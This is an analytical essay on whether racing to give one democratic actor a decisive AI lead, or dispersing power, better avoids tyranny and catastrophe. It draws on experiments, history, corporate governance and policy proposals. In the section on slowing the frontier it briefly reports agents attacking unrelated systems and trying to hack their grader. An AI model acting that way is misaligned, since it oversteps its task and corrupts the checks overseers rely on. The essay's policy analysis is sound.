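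Their first experiment had 478 participants, 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided anonymously how to divide money with followers sitting in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could keep that split, make the payments more equal, or take 50 extra points, which reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and took 180 from their followers. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader took extra money at the followers' expense.

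| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Something other than power could explain the result. Three followers lost 20 points each, while a single follower lost 60, so the harm may have seemed smaller when it was spread out. The fourth option was also more tempting. But rulers are in much the same position, since they can gain a great deal by taking a little from everyone.

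In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked the students what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 percent chose the selfish split. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. After five rounds, 72 of them, picked at random, got two more followers, and after ten rounds they could also choose the most lucrative option. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish split beforehand, 47 percent of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those with more power. Leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality test took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

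*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that power makes some people behave better. The study measured moral identity, how central fairness, honesty and kindness are to a person's sense of self, in 173 working adults and 102 students. In the experiment, some students wrote about a time when they had power and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Those who wrote about power took about 7.5 if their moral identity was weak and 5.5 if it was strong. The survey of working adults showed a similar pattern.

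If this is right, a good enough winner might even improve. But remembering power differs from having it, and the students who had real power over other people's money did worse. Larger reviews don't settle the matter. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that "state power", meaning a temporary feeling of power, had no significant average effect on how helpful or generous people were. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies, which concluded that power strengthens people's emotions and existing traits.

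An average effect near zero is not very reassuring when there will be only one winner. If power makes some people kinder and others crueller, the outcome depends on which kind of person wins, and a mistake could be permanent.

These experiments differ greatly from running a state. The students had power for minutes or hours, over sums of less than $100. A head of state has spent decades getting the job, works through thousands of officials and may come to believe that the country's survival requires something terrible. Some of the findings would also be absurd as a guide to policy. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) mentions one in which feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less so, which is not a sound basis for choosing between the United States and China. But the Swiss experiments resemble the world after a decisive victory more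 than they resemble ordinary politics in one respect, because the followers could not vote, strike, complain or leave.

### Whether secure power would make rulers kinder

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd argues that secure power improves people, and he gives several reasons why past rulers are a poor guide. Many monarchs faced death or torture, for themselves and their families, if they lost power. Subordinates also lied to rulers. One Soviet official promised Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. Other rulers wanted wealth that they could get only by hurting people, as when Leopold II of Belgium exploited the Congo for its rubber.

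A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could always ask it for the truth. Making everybody rich would cost almost nothing. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than ill, and that over decades of safety this goodwill would come to guide a ruler's actions. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance that the person in control is truly horrible at 1 to 10 percent. He stresses that he is very unsure, and he would prefer that nobody built such a system until people understood it better.

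There is some evidence that fear of losing power can make people use it worse. Nautilus describes an experiment in which students led a group but could lose the position if they performed badly. Those with a strong desire for dominance tended to exclude talented members, which protected their own position but hurt the group.

But security alone does not seem to make people kind. Nobody could identify, punish or replace the leaders in the Swiss experiments, yet most of those with the most power took the money. Herd could answer that these leaders had something to gain, while a ruler who already had everything would not. The argument therefore depends on abundance at least as much as on security, and it assumes that rulers at some point have enough.

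Leopold is a difficult case for this view. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to deal with a parliament, but in the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he answered to almost nobody. He was already very rich, and he spent much of his Congo income on monuments and palaces that he neither needed nor feared losing. A commenter on the essay similarly objects that someone who hurts others for a small profit is bad in the ordinary sense, even if they don't enjoy cruelty.

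A superintelligence could build a ruler's palaces without forced labour, but it could not satisfy every wish without harming people. Herd jokes that people might have to celebrate "Samday" every week for a while. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled gas-rich Turkmenistan until 2006, actually renamed January after himself and April after his mother. He also ordered the closure of hospitals outside the capital. He was less secure than Herd's imaginary ruler, but fear does not explain the closures, and he had the money to keep the hospitals open. He seems not to have cared much, and no one could force him to keep them open.

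The promise of honest advice also has a weakness, because an obedient AI would flatter a leader who told it to. Herd concedes that leaders might give that instruction, since they tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions.

Even if Herd is right, his argument gives little support for racing. He expects that most people now in power would produce very good outcomes if they gained complete control. That would strengthen premise 5 but weaken premise 4, which says that the candidates would use their power very differently. If absolute security improves almost everyone, it might improve China's leaders too, and a country would have less reason to risk a disaster to beat them.

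### Who comes next

A trustworthy leader eventually dies, retires or loses an election, and somebody else takes control of the same AI. Fourteen people have been president of the United States since the first atomic explosion. If each had only a 5 percent chance of abusing unlimited power, the chance that none of them would abuse it is about 49 percent. An ordinary democracy can usually survive a bad president because voters can choose another, but the first bad president with a decisive advantage could prevent anyone else from taking over. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that people who seized power could stay in control indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals.

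Leaders usually need other people's approval to gain power, which offers some protection against untrustworthy ones. *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016) reports the psychologist Dacher Keltner's finding that decent people are more likely than bullies to gain power, because others prefer to give it to them. Keltner also finds that decent people tend to become more selfish once they have power. The protection works only while a candidate needs other people's approval. A ruler who doesn't need it can leave power to a relative or a favourite. Four Roman emperors in a row adopted capable successors, and historians remember the period as unusually well governed. The fifth, Marcus Aurelius, left the empire to his son Commodus, whose reign ended in murder and civil war.

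A bigger prize also attracts more ruthless competitors. Herd accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, so the last contest before power became secure might be the most corrupting. The favoured actor would have to win that contest before the improvement Herd hopes for could begin.

A good leader could try to bind successors. Davidson and colleagues mention George Washington and most of the presidents after him, who chose not to seek a third term. That custom lasted until Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term in 1940. In 1951 the states ratified a constitutional amendment that made the limit compulsory. This was possible because Congress and the states still had power of their own.

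### When rulers no longer need the public

Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear that machines would obey orders that soldiers and police might refuse. Davidson and colleagues extend this worry to elected governments and to the rest of the workforce. Any ruler depends on officials to carry out policies and on workers to produce the wealth that the state taxes, which spreads power through society. AI that could replace all these people would end that dependence, and strikes would lose their force. Even people who had helped someone take power would be at risk afterwards, because AI could replace them too.

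Refusals to follow orders have mattered in the past. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped force Nixon from office.

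A government may replace people with machines without intending to seize power. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, a government under pressure from a rival power quickly replaces soldiers with robots. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. The problem becomes visible only when a leader gives an illegal order. A race makes this kind of haste more likely, so the strategy meant to protect democracy could help remove one of its safeguards, soldiers who can refuse illegal orders.

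Written constitutions may not fill the gap. Rose Hadshar, one of the paper's co-authors, says in an interview presented by Qureshi that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. A court that takes a year to rule can do little to check an AI workforce that can rebuild a government department in a week. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that earlier American presidents who expanded their powers still ran into human limits that AI removes.

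*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes the economic side of this. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many oil-rich states to neglect their citizens. A government that lives on taxes has a selfish reason to keep its people educated and healthy, but it has much less reason to do so if it can live on oil money. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect almost everywhere, because companies and governments would get their income from machines. Davidson and colleagues put spending on human labour at about half of the world's output, or roughly $50 trillion a year. If most of that money went to the owners of AI instead, ordinary people would lose much of their bargaining power, even if nobody meant them harm.

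The comparison with oil is helpful but not conclusive. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has shared the money widely. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic or is simply found more often in countries that were undemocratic anyway. Democracies also spend huge sums on retired people, who produce very little but do vote. A country can therefore avoid the curse if its people can still remove a government that neglects them. But a dominant actor with a machine army could ignore an election result, so voters would also need some way to enforce it.

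Herd writes that an all-powerful ruler's treatment of people would be "wholly the result of their preferences". He finds this reassuring because he thinks most people's preferences are kind. The same dependence on a ruler's preferences worries Drago and Laine, because good government has so far relied on more than kindness.

### How likely a few people are to take control

In November 2026 Torges estimated a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, meaning that they can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove them. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. It excludes cases where AI itself escapes control or where power becomes concentrated gradually without anyone seizing it.

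The figure is an informed guess. Torges gave each route to power a range, based on intuition and a simple model that relied on guesses, and added up the middles of the ranges. Including some less likely routes would bring the total to about 25 percent. His estimates for almost every route depend on his view that a country has about a 70 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Lowering that chance to 35 percent would cut the total roughly in half, and the difficulty of disarming several nuclear powers is a good reason to consider a lower number.

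Torges's breakdown of the risk is more informative than his total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies, which is what advocates of an American lead fear. Torges gives it 2 to 10 percent, and the middle of that range is about a quarter of his total. The other is an alliance between the elected leader of a democracy and a leading AI company, which would be a takeover by the favoured actor. Keeping China behind would not prevent such a takeover, and might make it easier by bringing the government and the company closer together.

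Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8 percent. Torges puts them lower because he expects a government to notice when one of its own companies grows too powerful, and to be able to rein it in. Current figures in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* support him, since no company earns as much as 1 percent of the world's output, while the largest country earns about a quarter.

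In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) takes the danger from companies more seriously. She compares AI to cars, which the police need because criminals have them. Governments will increasingly need AI to find weaknesses in software, detect fraud and defend themselves against other countries' AI. If they had to buy that protection from the company they were supposed to restrain, the legal power to stop it might not be enough. Several companies are now nearly level, so a government could turn to a competitor. Torges's low figure for companies is less convincing if one of them pulls far ahead, which is the situation the argument for a trustworthy winner assumes.

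### The American nuclear monopoly

There is one fairly good historical example of a democracy with a weapon that nobody else had. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to take over the world. Some people wanted it to be more aggressive. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, thought it should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless the Soviets accepted international control of atomic energy.

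Harry Truman's character was part of the reason for this restraint. On 10 August 1945, the day after the United States bombed Nagasaki, he ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his permission. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their weapons until a system of inspection was working. In 1948 Truman also turned down a request to give the military custody of the bombs instead of a civilian agency.

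But Truman also had little choice. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers found that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The nuclear monopoly was therefore never a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

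There were also checks at home. Soldiers wanted to leave the army and their families wanted them back, so the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. Truman's party lost control of Congress in 1946, and he had to face voters in 1948. Any attack would have needed air crews willing to fly and allies willing to lend their airfields. An actor with a decisive lead in AI might need none of these people. So the case is good evidence that a democracy can restrain itself while others have the power to resist, but much weaker evidence of how the same country would act if nobody had that power.

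America's treatment of its closest ally was less admirable. British scientists had helped start the atomic project and worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that the two countries would continue to collaborate fully after the war. Roosevelt died the following April. In 1946 Congress passed a law that made most sharing of atomic information illegal. Almost no one in Congress knew about the secret agreement. Britain decided to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

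This promise failed without anyone becoming corrupt. The man who made it died, and a legislature with other concerns took over. The junior members of a democratic AI coalition would run the same risk. Britain responded by building the weapon itself, but a country several years behind in AI might not be able to do the same.

### OpenAI and the limits of a charter

AI companies have made written promises about how they would handle great power, and OpenAI's are the oldest. In 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit set up a company that could take outside money but capped investors' profits, with the first investors limited to 100 times their investment. Profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the company and could dismiss its chief executive.

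In November 2023 the board used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Whether or not they had been right about him, their authority depended on the staff and on Microsoft. Here the need for other people's cooperation protected the leader instead of restraining him. Many employees trusted Altman, and many also held shares they would soon be able to sell.

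In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the company. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had the power to challenge it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The restructuring it completed that October left the nonprofit with the power to appoint the company's directors and a stake of about 26 percent, slightly smaller than Microsoft's. A safety committee can still stop the release of a model. But the restructuring removed the cap on profits, and at first the boards of the nonprofit and the company had largely the same members.

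The company dropped its original limits on how much money investors could make when it needed more investment. Nonprofit control survived mainly because public officials could insist on it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that nobody designed or tested corporate governance to handle political power, and warns that a chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. It tentatively suggests that a government should lead the first AGI project. That would bring in institutions with more experience of power, but it would also hand the project to a head of government, and heads of government feature in most of the takeovers that Torges fears.

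### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether to keep a promise to limit how the US government could use its model Claude. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

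On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, gave Dario Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth might declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force the company to cooperate. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. He refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

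The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for either of the excluded purposes. It argued, reasonably, that elected governments and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, not the company that sells it. People who distrust unelected technology executives have good reason to take this argument seriously. But American law still lets agencies buy a lot of personal data without a warrant, and AI could combine that data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. "Any lawful purpose" could therefore include much of what Anthropic was trying to prevent.

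This was a real test, and Anthropic kept its word despite considerable harm to itself. But in the same week it weakened a different commitment. Its responsible scaling policy had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell short, regardless of what competitors did. A new version dropped that unconditional promise because the company saw little benefit in stopping while others carried on. So Anthropic resisted its government but gave way to competition, which a careful company at the frontier expects to face every day.

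The episode is also evidence about the American government, which most versions of the argument want to lead in AI. Amodei's case for a democratic lead assumes that democracies will not use AI for repression at home, but here the government punished a supplier for insisting on a limit on that kind of use. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute "a warning shot" for how the risks of concentrated power will appear. It shows officials treating an outside limit on their use of AI as unacceptable while they still had courts, voters and competing suppliers to deal with, though it does not prove that the government planned mass surveillance.

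The courts did act as a check. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the designation. Competition meant that the government did not have to depend on one company, but also that one company's refusal could not achieve much. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement included similar limits, and OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance a few days later after criticism.

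If Anthropic had been the only company with such a model, the Pentagon could not have gone elsewhere. It would have had to accept the limits or take control of the technology, and Hegseth had already threatened to use a law that might have let him try.

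## Ways to keep a lead while limiting the leader

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only for itself, and the government found another supplier within hours. A law would bind every company and the government too. Other proposals would limit a leader by slowing AI development, sending inspectors into the companies, or giving rival countries a share of the results. People who favour these measures usually want to keep a democratic lead without relying on the leader's good character, though each measure would slow the leader somewhat.

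### Laws that bind the leading country

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI, but he does not assume premise 5, that they would stay trustworthy. In section 4 of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes four laws to help keep them trustworthy.

The most important limit concerns autonomous weapons. Amodei wants them to answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following orders. A court or legal review panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognize and respond to legitimate authority. This would settle in advance whether robot soldiers follow the law or the head of state when the two conflict. In the scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, nobody decides this. Amodei would also ban the army, and ideally the police, from using fully autonomous weapons against Americans at home.

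Of the other two laws, one would stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data and analysing it in bulk, which was part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The other would give anyone facing a prosecution or a regulatory case access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

These measures would not slow AI research, though they might slow the armed forces a little. Enemy hackers would have reason to attack an off switch, so weapons used abroad might need a different design. The right to equally good AI would be a greater burden on a government that wanted to keep its best models secret, because the government would have to share them with defendants or do without them in court.

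The laws would work only if the leader could not undo them. A president who controlled the weapons' software updates could remove the off switch, so Congress and the courts would need their own engineers to check the switch. They would also need to act early, because a government that already had an obedient machine army could ignore a new law. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act and that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in that time.

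### A trust to watch a company

Amodei wants checks on companies as well. He argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and mentions the East India Company, a British trading firm that came to govern much of India with its own army. His example of a check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

Under the rules Anthropic published in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. Directors chosen this way can put safety ahead of profit more easily than directors who answer to investors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trustees' powers without their consent, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The trustees could also face the same problem as OpenAI's board in 2023, which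 had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but could not run the company without its staff.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not slow the company down unless the directors it appoints decide to do so. It is a check on the company alone, and would offer little protection if the government took over the technology.

### Slowing the frontier

Laws against repression would not help if people lost control of AI altogether. In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should also improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The other was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm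 could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show plenty of it, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Holding back is worth little unless researchers use the time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls the ability to hold back "capability restraint" and lists it as a safety factor alongside safety research and the evaluation of risk.

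Amodei's plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
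3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once and has begun working with evaluators. In November, in the essay's second part, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, have the models tested and audited, and let outside evaluators work on site. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI research from becoming a fully self-improving loop, and control the overall pace of the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions. States should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that obey the federal law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

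The plan assumes that AI progress can feed on itself and that democracies must stay ahead. It conflicts with the strong form of premise 3 because it also assumes that companies, and perhaps rival governments, can agree to slow down. It would slow development more than any other measure here, and it is uncertain how much democracies could slow down without losing their lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports that Amodei would have democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Most estimates put that lead at three to eight months, which is shorter than the slowdown of a year or two he hopes for. A slowdown that long would require either a longer lead, which Amodei hopes to get through tighter export controls, or China slowing down too.

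The lead might shrink less than this suggests. *America First* argues that if Chinese developers make progress largely by copying American models, slower American releases would slow them too, without any treaty. It acknowledges that this is speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American ones. It also describes a scenario in which American companies slow their releases but continue development at nearly full speed in private. That would protect the lead but leave hardly any extra time for safety research, and it would widen the gap between what the companies have and what everyone else has. A speed limit therefore has to apply to work inside the companies, where only inspectors can check compliance.

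Critics disagree about whether the plan is strong enough. When Amodei proposed in June to let the government block the release of dangerous models, Amadori objected in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. The speed limit in the November essay is a step in that direction, but Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz supports many of the proposals but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

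The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the nonprofit Amodei suggests as an evaluator, has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A law requiring evaluators would remove the company's power to dismiss them, but it would not by itself supply enough people qualified to do the work.

### The White House accord

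On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

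The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, so a company that missed a deadline would be embarrassed but not penalized.

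The accord is compatible with every premise of the case for an American winner, and it barely slows AI development. Basu summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The public seems to want more than that. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 55 percent of respondents said slowing AI development would be good.

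The auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This helps against systems that hack other companies without being told to, but not against designers who intend to seize power, since their system would pass the audit by obeying them. An audit that guarded against this would need to restrain the signatories themselves. Torges estimates that one of the two most likely routes to a takeover is an alliance between an elected leader and a leading AI company, and the accord is an agreement between a president and the leading AI companies. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. None of this shows that anyone is planning a takeover, but it is a reason to want auditors who answer to someone other than the signatories, such as Congress.

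### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. On 18 September four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say the companies reached an illegal agreement largely through those public statements, and that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

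The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This pressure is the best argument for coordination, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. The plaintiffs reply that each company is free to slow down by itself, and that competition encourages responsible behaviour.

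Several executives praising the same essay in public is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, since none of them promised a particular pace by doing so. Amodei had also acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. But the worry behind the lawsuit is reasonable. Companies allowed to meet to set a speed limit could also use the meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers, and supporters of dispersal rely on those companies to check each other. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

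According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If Congress set the same limit on the pace of AI development for all the companies, they would not need to agree on anything. The legislation Amodei proposed in November is therefore a legally safer way to slow down than the voluntary coordination he suggested in September, though Congress may take longer to act.

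### A shared project and shared benefits

Countries could also build the most advanced AI together. They would pool their chips and researchers, vote on what to build, and forbid anyone to build a rival system elsewhere. Supporters of this idea accept premises 1 and 2. If one project is going to outgrow all the others, they want many countries to control it. They reject premise 3, since the shared project would be the agreement that the premise rules out. Amodei's coalition is looser, with every country keeping its own companies and full authority over its own affairs.

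The satellite organisation Intelsat shows how a leading country can share control and still benefit. The United States was far ahead in communications satellites when it founded Intelsat with its allies in 1964, and at first it held about 61 percent of the votes. A permanent agreement that came into force in 1973 limited every member to 40 percent. The United States gave up its majority but gained a worldwide network that other countries helped to pay for. Intelsat is an imperfect precedent for AI, because the Soviet Union stayed out and launched a competing organisation, and because no member could have used communications satellites to conquer the others.

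A shared AI project would create the single dominant power that Cotton-Barratt fears, and its safety would depend on who could physically take it over. If all the data centres were in the United States, an American president could send in troops and ignore the members' votes. To guard against this, the members could put the computers in several countries and design them to run a new model only with approval from more than one government. This would slow the project and give spies more sites to target. Setting up a project by treaty also takes time. The European physics laboratory CERN, often suggested as a model, started its first accelerator four years after its founders signed the convention in 1953, and none of them expected it to give anyone military power.

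A country could instead keep the project to itself and promise its rivals a share of the benefits. Suppose victory is worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. Raising one's chance of winning by 10 percentage points is then worth 10. If the winner keeps 70 and gives the loser 30, winning is worth only 40 more than losing, so the same improvement is worth 4. Both sides would have less reason to cut safety or to attack. Sharing also lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, and in their model lower enmity makes developers more careful.

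A promise to share AI's benefits would barely slow the leader, but the rival has to believe it. China could not enforce Aschenbrenner's proposed offer once America had won, and OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits when it needed more money. The leader would be more convincing if it handed something over early, such as medicines developed with AI or a stake in its companies. Handing over chips would be the most convincing, but it would also shorten the lead.

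Amodei's coalition would share its benefits mainly among its members. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the coalition as an alliance of like-minded democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies. China could join only by giving up AI-powered repression, and its government would probably see that as a threat to its survival. The offer may attract countries that have not chosen a side, but it does little to reassure China, the main rival.

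Even if the United States won the race, it would need some agreement with its rivals unless it was prepared to police the world by force. *Contain and Verify* argues that getting to powerful AI first does not stop China, or anyone else, from developing the same capability later. A leader that could prevent this would no longer have its main reason to hurry. It could stop at the level of AI needed to keep the peace and take decades over the next step. A country that races to a lead does not have to keep racing, although the people who won would probably be tempted to.

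### Whether limits give away the lead

Many people who want the United States to win think such limits are too risky. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that Amodei's plan threatens both ways of winning: reaching superintelligence first and publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Even if inspectors can visit a company, nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. China already leads in open models, and users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

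This is a good objection to some safety rules. Developers could still test an open model before publishing it, but a rule that they must be able to withdraw it afterward would amount to a ban on open models. If American companies stopped publishing their models, Chinese ones would gain users. Power inside the United States would also become more concentrated, because small companies and researchers depend on models they can run themselves.

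The usual reply to the rest of the objection is that the United States has far more chips. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at ten times China's and says the advantage is growing. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises the rest of the argument, which is that safety rules add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, while changes to export controls could leave the American advantage anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times. It agrees with most of these points but disputes the conclusion.

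The reply works well for testing. If safety tests take 2 percent of a developer's compute, and each doubling of compute adds 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index, the developer loses about 0.13 points, which the frontier gains in three or four days. The reply is weaker for a speed limit, which delays a country however many chips it has. A six-month delay could use up most of an eight-month lead and all of a three-month one. More chips would help the United States pull ahead again afterwards, but they would help less while rivals copy American models and rent American chips.

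A country can also slow down in one area and not in others. Bauschard points out that "leading in AI" could refer to cyberdefence, robots, factories or test scores, and that a gap matters only if it lets one side do something to the other. The United States could limit automated AI research, where loss of control is most likely, while spending more on drones and on defending its power grid. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for audits, evaluators and laws against repression, which would delay AI development by days or weeks. A slowdown of a year or more would require either a longer lead than the United States has now or cooperation from China.

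### A worked comparison

A formula can show how these disagreements combine. Let p be the chance that someone comes to dominate, q the chance that this is the favoured actor, and t the chance that the favoured actor stays trustworthy. Let m be the chance of a catastrophe, such as a war or a loss of control, that leaves nothing of value. A good winner counts as 1, a bad one as 0, and a world that nobody dominates as v. The expected value is then

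(1 − m)[pqt + (1 − p)v]

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose v is 0.6. If any actor comes to dominate, backing a winner gives a 70 percent chance that it is the favoured one. The race also brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Dispersal lowers the favoured actor's chance to 40 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent.

A supporter of backing might think that someone will dominate with a probability of 90 percent whatever anyone does, and that the favoured actor is 80 percent likely to stay trustworthy. The two strategies then score

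backing: 0.85 × (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.48

dispersal: 0.90 × (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.31

An opponent might think that backing a winner raises the chance of domination from 40 to 70 percent, and that the winner is only 50 percent likely to stay trustworthy. Dispersal then comes out ahead, 0.40 to 0.36. The table also shows what happens if the supporter changes only one of these beliefs.

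| Chance that someone dominates | Chance that the favoured actor stays trustworthy | Backing | Dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% either way | 80% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 90% either way | 50% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 70% with backing, 40% with dispersal | 80% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 70% with backing, 40% with dispersal | 50% | 0.36 | 0.40 |

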